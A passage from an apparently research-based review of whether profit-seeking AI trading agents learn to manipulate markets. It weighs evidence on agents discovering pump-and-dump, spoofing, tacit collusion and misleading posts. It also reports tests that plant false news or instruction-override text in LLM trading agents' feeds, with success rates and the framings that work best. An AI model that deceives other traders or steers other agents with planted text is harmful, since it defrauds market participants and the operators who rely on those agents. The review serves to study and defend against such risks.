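| Reading agent joined, no posts | Posting agent | +$15 | $156 | 0.1 |
| Posting agent joined, no posts | Reading agent | −$28 | $11 | 2.7 |

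The clearest effect in the table, which involves no posts, is that sharing the exchange with the posting agent cost the reading agent $28 a day. This is more than ten times the additional loss when the posts reached its feed. The posting agent gained $15 when the reader joined, which Byrd also takes as a sign that it was exploiting the reader's orders, but a change that small is indistinguishable from zero.

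Comparing the posting arm with the 720 runs without a reader supports Byrd's conclusion more strongly than the direct comparison does. Those runs can serve as a larger control group because the posting agent hardly seemed to benefit from the reader's presence alone. The posting arm beat them by $285, or 1.8 standard errors, which is still below the usual threshold of about two.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that one result gives no information about another, which is probably false. If Byrd divided the trials evenly, each combination of stock and day (a "stock-day") appears four times in each arm. Both arms replay the same days, so a better analysis would compare results within each stock-day, which would remove the variation between stock-days. If that variation made up more than about 53% of the total variation in profit, the $270 gain would exceed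 two standard errors in that analysis. The published tables do not separate variation between stock-days from variation within them. But nine related symbols on five days offer little evidence about other days, no matter how often the simulator replays them.

With more trials, such as the 720 per arm in the test without a reader, the standard error would have been about $99, and the experiment would usually have detected a true gain of $270.

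### What the spread of results suggests

In seven of the nine symbols, the largest loss and the largest gain in the arm without posts were within 5% of each other in size. The agent may have learned to buy or short 1,000 shares at the start and hold that position, which would produce this pattern. Its profit would then be plus or minus 1,000 times the change in price over the hour, depending on the side it chose.

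Results look similar in the simulator paper, where Byrd trained the same kind of agent, without posts, on five days from 2024. On 3 September, a quarter of the runs lost at least $245 and another quarter made at least $245. The average result over all five days was a loss of about $4.

Some profits in the main study also match to the cent across experiments. With and without posts, the best result for Palantir was $690.00 and the worst for SPY was a loss of $3,344.45. The cutoff for the top quarter of Alphabet's results was $1,504.96 both when the posting agent traded alone and when it posted to the reader. A post that moved the price at which the simulator valued the agent's shares would have changed these amounts, so the posts appear to have made no difference to profit in these runs.

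If the agent held one position for the hour in many runs, its average result depends mostly on how often it chose the right side. With posting, the average rose largely because fewer runs lost heavily, which fits this explanation. Posting changed the best result by no more than about 2% in six of the nine symbols, but it improved the 25th-percentile result in eight. For SPY, that result went from a loss of $1,975 to a gain of $238.

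A few lucky runs could produce such a shift. If one Nvidia run switched from losing $3,650 to making $3,650, the average of 20 runs would rise by $365. Two such switches would more than account for Nvidia's whole gain of $521. Chance could also work against the posting arm. A single loss of $7,405 lowered Alphabet's average in that arm by $370, and without it Alphabet's decline would have been much smaller.

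The baseline was unstable for Nvidia. Median profit on Nvidia was $1,721 when the posting agent traded alone, $451 when a reader joined without receiving posts, and $1,724 when the reader received the posts. Profit with the posts was nearly four times what it was when the reader received none, but almost the same as when the posting agent traded alone.

An effect of posting could also have been hard for the agent to learn. Spread evenly over the 120 or so decisions in an hour, $270 comes to $2.25 per decision. The spread of the hourly results suggests that ordinary price movements changed the value of the agent's holdings by roughly $170 between decisions. Under the two-standard-error guide used earlier, detecting $2.25 against that noise would take about 23,000 decisions, and each trial had only a few hundred. This estimate is rough because the agent saw the same recorded prices on every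 pass and could have learned to predict some of the movement. However, remembering prices would help it choose a side, but would not help it learn what a post does.

### The missing links between post and profit

The posts can work as Byrd proposes only if the reader sees them. The posting agent wrote about two posts a minute, while the prepared feed added at least 100 a minute. If the reader drew ten at random from the combined posts, it would see one of the agent's less than one time in five, and that post would have to outweigh nine others. The agent's posts would have much more influence if the simulator always showed them to the reader. The paper says that the posts entered the feed, but it doesn't give the size of the reader's sample or mention any special treatment for them.

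Byrd's explanation also requires the posting agent to have learned to match the tone of its posts to its holdings. Both numbers were available in the simulator at every decision, so Byrd could have reported how closely they were related. Byrd includes example posts but does not report this relationship or what the agent held when it wrote them. A lack of any relationship would count heavily against the explanation, although a strong one would not prove manipulation.

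Even a reliable difference between the arms would not prove that the agent had learned a strategy. Random posts could make the reader trade worse by diluting the useful information in its feed, and the posting agent might profit from those trades. Byrd did not run a third arm with randomly chosen tones, which would separate that effect from a learned strategy.

The missing out-of-sample results matter for a similar reason. An agent can memorise whether a recorded hour ended higher or lower, but that won't help it trade the next hour. A rule such as "praise what you own" should keep working, because the reader follows the same fixed rule all day. If posting raised profits in a later period, the gain would be hard to attribute to memorised prices. Byrd already ran an out-of-sample test for the agent trading alone.

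Byrd acknowledges that the reader is simple and proposes replacing it with one that learns when to use the feed. Future studies could then test how much manipulation makes a reader start to ignore the feed. In the published experiment, the reader would have kept responding the same way even if every post had cost it money.

### How later work has used the result

No replication appears to have been published, but later papers have cited the finding with too few qualifications. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, reports that the posting agent learned to manipulate the reader and raised its profit by about 50%. It does not mention that the result is in-sample or that the original paper gives no significance test, although it warns elsewhere that backtests overstate live performance.

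Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, studied a related situation with ten language-model agents on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange. Bitcoin and two other established assets followed recorded prices that the agents could not move, but the agents could create tokens whose prices depended on their own trading. In one sequence, an agent launched a token, others promoted it, followers bought it, and the creator tried to sell. This setup avoids one weakness of Byrd's market because the buyers were agents that could respond to what they read.

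But Li and colleagues assigned the scheme in advance. They prompted one agent to launch a token, recruit a promoter and plan an exit; the promoter to build enthusiasm and sell early; and the small investors to trust confident messages. The agents chose their own wording and timing. The experiment therefore examines how agents carry out a scheme they are given. Byrd's experiment remains the only direct test of whether a trader rewarded for profit alone would discover one.

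## Do learning traders also mislead others through prices and orders?

Unlike the reading agent in Byrd's experiment, many trading programs read no text. They read prices and the order book, which anyone can change by trading or placing an order. Researchers have trained several kinds of agents purely for profit in simulated markets, and some learned to move prices and profit from the traders who reacted. This evidence is larger and more varied than the evidence on text, but almost all of it comes from simulations.

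### Evolving a pump and dump

Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, tested a program that started with no trading strategy. At each of 800 points in a simulated session, it could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta generated 10,000 random lists of 800 actions, ran each list through the simulated market and ranked them by profit. The program kept the best 400 lists unchanged. It replaced about 65% of the rest with lists spliced together from two of the top 400, then gave each action in the lists outside the top 400 a 20% chance of being replaced with a randomly chosen one. It repeated this process for 1,500 generations.

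This method, a genetic algorithm, scores a whole session at once. It therefore avoids credit assignment, the problem in reinforcement learning of working out which action earned the money.

The other 900 traders forecast the next price from the share's true value, its recent price trend and a random guess. Mizuta drew each trader's weight on the trend from a range 100 times as wide as the range for true value, so most of them were strong trend followers. These traders were in effect reading agents whose feed was the price.

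With the winning list, the program bought heavily around tick 2,000 (each order advances the clock by one tick), and the price rose. Around tick 3,000 the program was buying much less, but the price kept rising because the other traders took the earlier rise as a reason to buy. The program then sold to them between about ticks 4,000 and 6,000. Mizuta valued any shares left at the end at their true value, so the program could profit from the inflated price only by selling to other traders.

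Mizuta also ran the search with prices fixed at the levels they would have reached without the program. In the winning list, the program mostly bought shares when they were priced below their true value, which is an ordinary investment strategy. The two searches differed only in whether the program's trades could move prices, so the pump resulted from that ability and not from a quirk of the search method.

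However, every list faced the same 900 traders making the same random choices. The program therefore learned a list for one particular session rather than a rule that could be tested on new ones. Mizuta ran the full search only once, arguing that a single case is enough to show that discovery is possible. That is true, but the search took 15 million simulated sessions, or about 60,000 years if each session stood for a trading day.

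### Orders placed for show

Spoofing is more like posting than Mizuta's pump is, because an order that never trades costs almost nothing. The learning problem is also similar. A trader who wants to sell gains by displaying buy orders, and vice versa, so the agent must learn to choose which side to display based on what it wants to trade, just as a posting agent must learn to match the tone of its posts to its holdings.

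Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that an early study by Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang (2016) included spoofing among the agent's available actions and used reinforcement learning to find out when each action was profitable. The study therefore did not test whether an agent could discover spoofing.

Byrd went further in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). He first put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated market and trained a recogniser on its sequences of orders. He then replaced the program with a reinforcement learner rewarded for profit, which discovered spoofing by itself as its best strategy. (Byrd later used the recogniser to train the agent out of it.)

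*Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) uses a model to work out when an algorithm would learn to mislead other traders with its orders. The trader in the model is a market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell. When it holds too many or too few shares, it can place misleading orders to attract the trades it needs. Cartea and colleagues conclude that algorithms manipulate the order book more often when the market maker is more willing to bear the risk of holding shares. They also find that conditions in Nasdaq order data would allow an algorithm to learn to do this, but they do not identify one that has.

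### Cooperation without communication

Cartea and colleagues also find that two learning market makers can coordinate their manipulation. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies coordination among speculators who have private information about an asset's value.

Their agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. In the standard version, the agent updates the entry after each step by blending the old estimate with the latest experience:

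$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the profit just earned, $s'$ is the next situation, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\alpha$ is the weight on new experience. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries another, and it does so less often as training goes on.

Speculators who trade aggressively on the same information reduce each other's profits. They would each earn more over time if they all traded less aggressively, as a cartel would. Goldstein reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that the agents reached this outcome when the market had little noise or a lot of it, but not when it had a moderate amount.

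With little noise, the agents learned that if their trades pushed the price past a threshold, the others would start trading aggressively, so they held back. They could detect from the price alone whether another agent had stopped holding back. With a lot of noise, a few unlucky losses gave aggressive trading a low score in each agent's table, and the agents stopped trying it before further trades could correct the score. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

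This kind of collusion doesn't require misleading anyone. But the noisy case shows that agents can earn unusually high profits without learning a clever strategy, so a rise in a posting agent's profit would be weak evidence that it had learned to exploit its reader.

### Planning a bubble

In a second study, the agents do exploit other traders. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls; arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but are too constrained to eliminate it; and a small number of informed speculators.

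The example below shows how such speculators can profit, using a much simpler model than the study's. As in the earlier examples, each share bought raises the price by $0.0001. In each step, the followers buy 5,000 shares for every dollar the price rose in the previous step, or sell 5,000 for every dollar it fell. Everyone who trades in a step trades at the average of the prices before and after that step.

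| Step | Speculators | Followers | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 1,000 | – | $20.00 | $20.10 |
| 2 | – | Buy 500 | $20.10 | $20.15 |
| 3 | Sell 1,000 | Buy 250 | $20.15 | $20.075 |
| 4 onwards | – | Sell 750 in total | $20.075 | $20.00 |

The speculators pay an average of $20.05 and receive $20.1125, which earns them $62.50, or $52.50 after the spread. The followers lose $62.50. The speculators' $62.50 profit equals xLq, the profit a misleading post would earn. The followers' purchases have the same effect as the reading agent's purchase, but they respond to a price rise instead of a post.

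The first step is profitable only if the later steps follow, which makes the scheme hard for basic Q-learning to find. Suppose that a three-step scheme pays $30 at the end, that the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 and that all Q-table entries start at zero. With almost no discounting, the first complete run raises the entry for the last step to $3 and leaves the other two at zero. The second run raises the middle entry to $0.30. The entry for the first purchase doesn't rise until the third run, when it reaches $0.03. The agent has to complete the whole sequence by chance many times before the first purchase looks worthwhile.

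Goldstein calls this basic version "reactive" because the agent only reacts to past outcomes. The second study uses "coupled" Q-learning, also known as AI planning, which gives the agent some structure for anticipating later events. An agent that can predict how its purchase will change later prices can use that prediction to value the purchase, without waiting for repeated updates to pass later rewards back to earlier entries in its table.

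In Goldstein's account, the planning agents push the price above the asset's value and then sell together, while reactive agents in the same setting behave differently. The manipulation he illustrates starts from a real increase in value, which the speculators exaggerate. An agent that posts text could also exaggerate good news, and it would be harder to catch than one that invents news because part of each post would be true.

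Cooperation is harder here than in the first study. Suppose a bubble has lifted the price to $20.30 and two speculators hold 500 shares each. If they sell together, both receive an average of $20.25 per share. If one sells first, it receives $20.275 and the other gets $20.225, so selling first earns $12.50 more than selling together. This gain grows with the size of the position, and if everyone expects the others to sell early, no large bubble forms. Dou adds that without a large bubble, speculators who stop cooperating are hard to punish. The agents nevertheless learned to coordinate without communicating, using what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules".

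The speculators converged on these bubbles when feedback trading was strong. Similarly, manipulating text pays only if the reader's response is large enough to cover the cost of trading. Goldstein's account shows the bubble in a chart of prices and trades but doesn't report the speculators' profit, so it is stronger evidence that they found the scheme than of how much they earned from it.

Planning helps a trading agent mislead other traders, but it isn't essential. Mizuta's program, for example, tried a huge number of complete sequences of trades and kept the profitable ones.

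### Learning against modelling

An agent that needed thousands of years of practice would pose little threat in a real market. Tsaknaki and colleagues test how well an agent can do with only 500 practice sessions. They compare this agent with a trader who knows the correct formula for the market but must estimate the numbers in it.

Their market contains no followers to deceive. The opportunity comes entirely from the curved price impact described earlier. Each trade also has a temporary cost that affects only its own price. If $x_k$ is the quantity bought at step $k$ (negative for a sale) and there are $n$ steps, the expected profit from a round trip is

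$$-\sum_{k=2}^{n} x_k\big(f(x_1)+\dots+f(x_{k-1})\big)-\kappa\,(x_1^2+\dots+x_n^2).$$

The function $f$ gives the lasting effect of each trade on the price, so the bracket after $x_k$ is how far earlier trades have moved the price. The trader adds to its profit by selling after its own purchases have raised the price. The last term is the temporary cost, which grows with the square of each trade's size, so the trader can't profit without limit by trading more. The true value of $\kappa$ is 0.0003, there are 21 steps, and the agent can trade at most 15 shares in a step.

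The full-information benchmark uses the true numbers. Many schedules are better than any similar schedule without being the best overall, so Tsaknaki and colleagues start a numerical search from 500 random schedules and keep the best result. They also calculate a simpler pump and dump that buys at one constant speed and sells at another. The more realistic competitor first observes 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, estimates the numbers from them and then searches for the best schedule.

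The table gives the average profit per session in ten-thousandths. A star marks an average that differs from zero at the 5% level over 1,000 new sessions. Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated the estimation methods 100 times, and the percentages show the share of repetitions whose result differed from zero.

| Method | Volatility 0.002 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.0168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers, best schedule found | 23* | 25 | 48 |
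| True numbers, two speeds | 13* | 14 | 32 |
| Numbers estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 (36%) | 1 (5%) | −4,082 (33%) |
| Numbers estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 (54%) | −2,562 (34%) | −5,942 (46%) |
| Learning agent, 500 sessions | 5* | 5* | 11 |

At the middle volatility, only the learning agent made a statistically detectable profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues also call the two-speed schedule and the 5,000-order method significantly profitable there, but their figures don't support this. The two-speed schedule has a p-value of 0.07, and the 5,000-order method passed the significance test in 5% of repetitions, about what chance would produce.

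The agent made about a fifth as much as the best schedule with the true numbers. Its profit was easier to detect because it took much smaller risks, with a standard deviation of 0.0077 per session compared with 0.0501.

The estimation methods lost money because their estimates of $\kappa$ were too noisy, so their losses are weak evidence about learning. With 500 orders at the highest volatility, the standard error was 0.0017, more than five times the true value of $\kappa$, so the estimate could easily come out near zero or negative. A trader who believes that large orders cost nothing extra will trade up to the limit. Trading 15 shares at every step would actually cost about 1.4 per session, far more than the scheme can earn. A competitor that traded less when it was unsure of its estimates would have been harder to beat.

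Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that high volatility prevents a trader from exploiting the opportunity. Judging by their figures, it more likely prevented the test from detecting the profit. In this model, price noise does not change the expected profit of a fixed schedule. The standard deviation of the agent's results was about 2.6 times the volatility in all three markets, as expected if the agent had learned almost the same schedule each time.

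If the agent bought steadily and then sold everything at the end, that figure implies purchases of about 0.048 shares per step, and the formula gives an expected profit of about 0.00045. Detecting this profit at two standard errors would take about 500 sessions at the lowest volatility and 37,000 at the highest. These calculations are not in the paper. The published reward's bias towards steady buying, noted earlier, would explain how the agent learned the same schedule despite so much noise.

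An agent can therefore manipulate prices before anyone, including its operator, has enough data to see that this is profitable. But because of the reward, the experiment is weaker evidence than Mizuta's that a search for profit alone leads to manipulation.

### What changes when the signal is a post

Mizuta's program and Byrd's spoofing agent both learned to manipulate without being instructed to mislead. Mizuta's program did so by exploiting traders who responded predictably to a signal, and a posting agent has the same kind of opportunity when its reader is predictable. Looking ahead should also help a posting agent, because its schemes follow the same sequence of buying, changing what others believe, and then selling.

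Sending a signal through text is much cheaper than sending it through trades. In the bubble example, the speculators had to buy 1,000 shares to get the followers to buy, and they would have lost the $10 spread if nobody had followed. An agent that already owns shares can post at almost no cost and try another post if the reader ignores the first. It can also experiment more freely during training, because it avoids the half-spread cost of each random trade.

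But manipulating prices by buying shares is easier to learn than manipulating other traders through text. Buying shares gives an agent a position and also raises the price, which benefits that position. An agent that posts text has to learn which messages benefit its position. Results on pump and dump therefore understate how hard text manipulation is to learn. The spoofing results are a better guide because a spoofer also has to learn which false signal benefits its position.

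Prices also reach everyone who trades on them, whereas a post may not be in the sample a reader sees. A reader can discount a post from an unreliable author, but traders usually can't tell from a price who moved it. The followers in these simulations also obey fixed rules, so Mizuta's traders did not change how they responded to a rising price, however often the program had profited from them.

### Would the same thing happen in a real market?

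Goldstein argues that these simulations are a better guide to real markets than most laboratory experiments. People may behave differently in a laboratory than in the field, but AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". He also says researchers can repeat such experiments cheaply on a large scale, and that market data would be a poor substitute because they do not show which traders use which algorithms.

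He is right that a simple trading algorithm will not behave better just because it is in an experiment, though this is less certain for language models, which can sometimes recognise a test. But an algorithm's behaviour also depends on the market in which it learned. Mizuta's search produced a manipulator or an ordinary investor depending on whether trades could move prices. In the first study by Dou and colleagues, collusion disappeared at intermediate levels of noise. The same three economists conclude in the abstract of another paper, included in the programme for the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026), that whether AI traders stabilise or destabilise a market "depends critically on the market environment".

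To predict what agents will do on a real exchange, a researcher would therefore need to know how strongly real traders follow prices, how long price impact lasts and how much noise there is. It isn't enough to know that the agents don't behave differently just because they are in a simulation.

Learning algorithms may be hard to predict even when the researcher controls the whole market. In the Atlanta Fed's panel discussion *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), the economist Thierry Foucault described an experiment in which learning algorithms set the price of an asset and typically failed to reach competitive prices. He said their behaviour was easy to describe but very hard to predict or explain. Foucault shares Goldstein's concern that algorithms could learn to manipulate prices without being programmed to. But if small changes in a market can produce surprising behaviour,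 results from one simulated market may not hold in another.

The simulations are most directly relevant to firms that train their own agents in similar ones. An agent trained on recorded prices can't learn that its trades move the market, so a firm that wants its agent to account for price impact has a good reason to use a simulator that responds to orders. Mizuta's results suggest that an agent could also learn manipulation in such a simulator. If the simulated traders are easier to fool than real ones, the agent could then try to manipulate a real market and lose the firm money.

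## How easily are automated readers steered, in tests and in real markets?

Byrd's reading agent followed a fixed formula, so enough posts of one tone were bound to move it. A reader built on a large language model has no such formula, so several groups have tested how one responds by planting text in its feed and watching its orders. Most of their attackers followed a script and none of them traded, so the tests show how far text can move a reader, but not whether a profit-seeking agent would learn to move it.

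The idea predates these agents. In 2022, Xie, Wang and colleagues misled three stock-prediction models by adding a slightly altered tweet to their input, which caused significant losses in simulated trading (*A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*). The attacker needed no access to an investor's model or data, according to IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet*.

### False news against false instructions

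The largest test so far, *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), covers about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. It used a simple trading agent built around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each decision, the agent received recent prices, statistics computed from them, its own position and a passage of news, and returned an order to buy, sell or hold. Wang and Saxena recorded the order based on the ordinary news, then added one planted item and ran the agent again. Their attack success rate is the share of trials in which the action or the number of shares changed. In 150 repeat runs with nothing planted, the order never changed, so random variation in the model's output does not explain the results.

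| Planted text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A single false fact | 79.1% |
| False technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One conclusion credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| A selective summary of the evidence | 52.5% |
| A claimed change in market mood | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| **Instructions to the agent** | **13.8%** |

The last row covers text that tries to override the agent's orders, which is the focus of most research on language-model security. Some of those attacks relied on tools that this agent did not have, and excluding those attacks, the figure is 16.2%. Wang and Saxena explain the gap by saying that the agent will not drop its trading policy because of instructions in a post, but the policy requires it to act on news.

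The choice of stock mattered more than the kind of text. Success rates ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, so the average of 61.7% could be very different for another set of stocks and texts.

### Facts steer better than tone

Two of the planted items, both damaging reports about a company's senior executives, changed the decision in every trial on all 15 stocks. Repeated trials on one stock are not independent, so Wang and Saxena count this as 15 successes out of 15, which gives a 95% interval of 78% to 100%.

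A posting agent also needs the changed decisions to favor its own holdings. In a second set of 990 trials, with planted items that imitated real kinds of corporate and economic news, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the item suggested. False regulatory news changed 67% of decisions, and 91% of those changes went in the intended direction, so it produced the intended trade in about 61% of trials. Items that only claimed a shift in mood changed 26% of decisions, and barely half of those changes went in the intended direction, so they produced the intended trade in about 13% of trials.

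The agent in Byrd's experiment chose only the tone of its posts. These two figures suggest that a language-model reader responds 4.6 times more weakly to tone than to a concrete claim. If so, the earlier two-standard-error guide implies that a posting agent would need about 20 times as many examples to learn the effect of tone as to learn the effect of a concrete claim. Byrd's writing model sometimes invented facts, and a reader might react to those, but the posting agent would then be learning from claims it had not chosen.

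Good news also worked better than bad in every matched pair. A false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the agent usually having no position, so that good news gives it a reason to buy but bad news often gives it no reason to trade. The earlier account of learning assumed that the reader responds equally to praise and criticism. With this reader, a posting agent would probably learn to praise assets it owns sooner than to criticize assets it has shorted, although the two items that never failed were both negative.

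The wording of a false claim may matter as much as the claim itself. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from one of the two reports that had always worked, its success rate fell to zero. Hedged wording cut success by 60% to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds to how credible a report looks and does not check the evidence. The experiment is small for such a broad conclusion, since they tested each version of a report only five times, on one stock. They also note that an earlier study of news-reading forecasting models found that the claimed publisher made no difference.

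Text can mislead without being false. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a test on agents that set prices for goods. A rival changed how market data were presented but left every number the same, and the agents' prices still shifted.

### How much of the feed a post has to fill

In Byrd's market, a post competed with every other post in the reader's sample, but Wang and Saxena found no such competition. They surrounded one false report with up to 240 other headlines, and it still changed every decision on the three stocks they tried. The other headlines were general market commentary drawn from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the report, so the test shows only that volume alone does not cancel the effect of a striking claim. An honest report from the same day that said the opposite might cancel it.

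Volume does matter for posts that offer only opinion. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, a team of language-model agents read a feed that included planted, strongly negative posts about Apple. Over one month, the team's return fell by 0.6 percentage points when planted posts made up 15% of the posts it read, by 3.2 points at 30% and by 4.4 points at 75%. When the planted posts were positive or negative at random, returns rose by 0.9 to 2.3 points.

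These random posts are similar to the random-tone condition that Byrd did not test. They did not make the reader trade worse, but the test covered only one stock for one month, so the result may not generalize.

### What the reader is already doing

The effect of false text can depend on what the agent was already about to do. In the tests by Wang and Saxena, false technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold and 12% when it had been about to buy. An agent with no plan to trade had no reason to doubt the figures, whereas one about to buy already had real indicators that supported the purchase. Agents that already owned the stock never changed their decision, because they had been about to sell and the bad news also supported selling.

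The effect of planted news also depended on the operator's settings. Across five stocks, the news changed 70% of the agent's decisions when it was set to trade aggressively and 28% when it was set to trade conservatively.

Byrd's posting agent could not observe the reader's holdings. Against a reader like this one, the same post would sometimes work and sometimes fail for no reason the agent could observe, which would add to the noise in its training. The agent would learn faster if it could infer the reader's position from recent trades.

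### Larger models and teams of models

A more capable model resists some false text. Wang and Saxena's five strongest items changed 65% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions and 44% of those made by the larger GPT-4o. GPT-4o ignored false indicators and false agreement between sources, apparently because both conflicted with data in its prompt. False facts, which conflicted with nothing in the prompt, still changed 93% of its decisions. For GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons at length before answering, the five items changed 45% of decisions. It often acted on false facts about the three stocks it held, but never on those about the two it did not hold.

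These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because in most of the trials the planted item came last, under a label that marked it as adversarial. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines. Across the four models tested, unlabelled items changed between 46% and 72% of decisions. A posting agent would not label its posts, so the main results probably understate what it could do. However, the further test used the twelve items that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so its percentages may be higher than typical items would produce.

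Dividing the work among several models can help, depending on who reports to whom. Wang and Saxena compared four arrangements on eight stocks.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| Three analysts who debate, then a trader | 74% |
| News analyst, then risk evaluator, then trader | 28% |
| Three analysts, then an aggregator, then a trader | 9% |

The false story appeared in at least one intermediate agent's output in every run of all three teams, but the teams differed in what reached the trader. An aggregator passed on a cautious summary, while a debate made the story look like a consensus. Part of the benefit could have come from a team simply trading less, so Wang and Saxena scored each team again, against its own decisions on clean news. The aggregator's figure barely changed, to 10%, while the debate's rose to 84%.

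*Contagion on the Trading Floor* supports the same conclusion. The negative posts reduced a single agent's return by 5.2 to 6.2 percentage points, more than they reduced the team's at any dose. A team whose coordinators each compared two kinds of source before combining their views lost at most 1.1 percentage points.

### An attacker that adapts

None of these attackers learned anything. The closest published work to a posting agent is *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which attacked a Bitcoin trading agent every day for 60 days. The program rewrote real news in small ways that changed its financial meaning, and kept only versions that stayed close to the original and that a detector was unlikely to flag. It also tracked which tactics had changed the agent's decisions and used those more often.

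Fake items made up 69% of the news that the agent retrieved, and the attack changed its decision on 16 of 60 days (26.67%). (*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes the 69% as the share of fake items that reached a decision, which is a different quantity.) When Liu and colleagues switched off the adaptation, the attack changed 13 decisions. They take this as evidence that feedback strengthens the attack, but a difference of three decisions in 60 could easily be chance.

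The program also had two advantages that a posting agent would lack. First, it could edit the target agent's own instructions, such as by making it overconfident. Without those edits, it changed 14 decisions. Second, it received feedback on which decisions it had changed, because Liu and colleagues ran the target agent again on clean news and compared the two runs. A posting agent can't observe what its target would have done otherwise, so it would have to learn from its own profit, which is a much noisier signal. The program benefited only slightly from adaptation even with better feedback, which suggests that a posting agent may also gain little.

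### Why the rates differ so much

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) simulated 14 months of trading in which an attacker altered headlines on a single day, in ways a human reader would not notice. FinBERT, a finance language model, misread the altered headlines 67% or 99% of the time, depending on the kind of alteration. The trading system's annual return fell by up to 17.7 percentage points and, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, by 3.67 points on average. The system still made a profit, so its owner might never have suspected anything.

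Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *TradeTrap*, fed fake news of crises and breakthroughs to two kinds of agent trading about 100 US stocks for a month. An agent that chose its own tools and sources returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with real news and 5.26% with fake news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps returned 5.83% with fake news. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its result on clean data, but their table doesn't include that result. The table does show that the fixed agent had much less money at risk, with an average of only 27% invested, against 69% for the other agent.

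| Study | What the attacker could change | What the study measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One added item | Changed orders | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Daily news, and the agent's instructions | Changed daily decisions | 27% |
| Rizvani and colleagues | Existing headlines on one day | Misread headlines | 67% or 99% |
| Yan and colleagues | News and social media | Monthly return | 11.6% fell to 5.3% |
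| *Contagion on the Trading Floor* | 15% to 75% of posts read | Monthly return | Down 0.6 to 4.4 points |

The 62% and 27% figures are the best ones to compare because both count changed decisions. Wang and Saxena could invent dramatic events, and their agent read each one just before deciding. Liu and colleagues had to stay close to real news, and their agent also drew on a memory of earlier days. Their attack took up far more of the feed but changed a smaller share of decisions, which fits the finding that a striking claim matters more than volume. The FinBERT figures cover one component of a trading system, and misreading a headline changes an order only if the rest of the system would have acted on it.

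### Changed trades are not lost money

Steering an agent can increase its returns. Wang and Saxena planted false good news every day for two months, and the agent, which started with $10,000, ended with an average of $1,309 more than it would have with clean news. Most of the gain came from one stock, Micron, that happened to rise. Sustained bad news cost the agent an average of $309. In tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent earned 23.5% on clean news and between 40% and 53% under the three rival attacks included for comparison.

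These results look puzzling beside the earlier round trip, where the posting agent's gain came from the reader's loss. But all these tests replay recorded prices, which the reader's buying cannot move, so the reader does not overpay and nobody gains from having traded ahead of it. The tests can measure how much the reader buys because of a post, but not what that purchase is worth to whoever wrote the post.

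The agent in Wang and Saxena had $20,000 to trade with, and each false item of good news led it to place orders worth about $16,000. By a rough estimate, using the share price and price impact from the earlier round trip, that would buy about 800 shares and raise the price by eight cents. A posting agent with 1,000 shares would make $70 after the spread. In a heavily traded stock such as Apple, a $16,000 order would barely move the price, so the scheme would need many readers that respond to the same post in the same way.

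### Many readers of one post

If different readers made different mistakes, their orders would partly cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how much cancellation to expect. They gave seven language models the same 64 market situations and set aside the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and value explained. For N models whose remaining behaviour has variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

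$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2.$$

Only the first term shrinks as more models are added. In their data, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging eight independent models would have cut the variance to about 0.003, but with the measured correlation it falls only to about 0.011. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and whether models came from the same company made no clear difference. An operator therefore can't count on avoiding a shared mistake by picking a different supplier.

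Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With ordinary commentary in their prompts, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. In another condition, every model received eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, and nothing contradicted them, so the test is closer to full control of the feed than to a few posts among many. The result shows that the models' tendency to agree, which helps a market when the shared information is right, causes pricing errors when that information is wrong.

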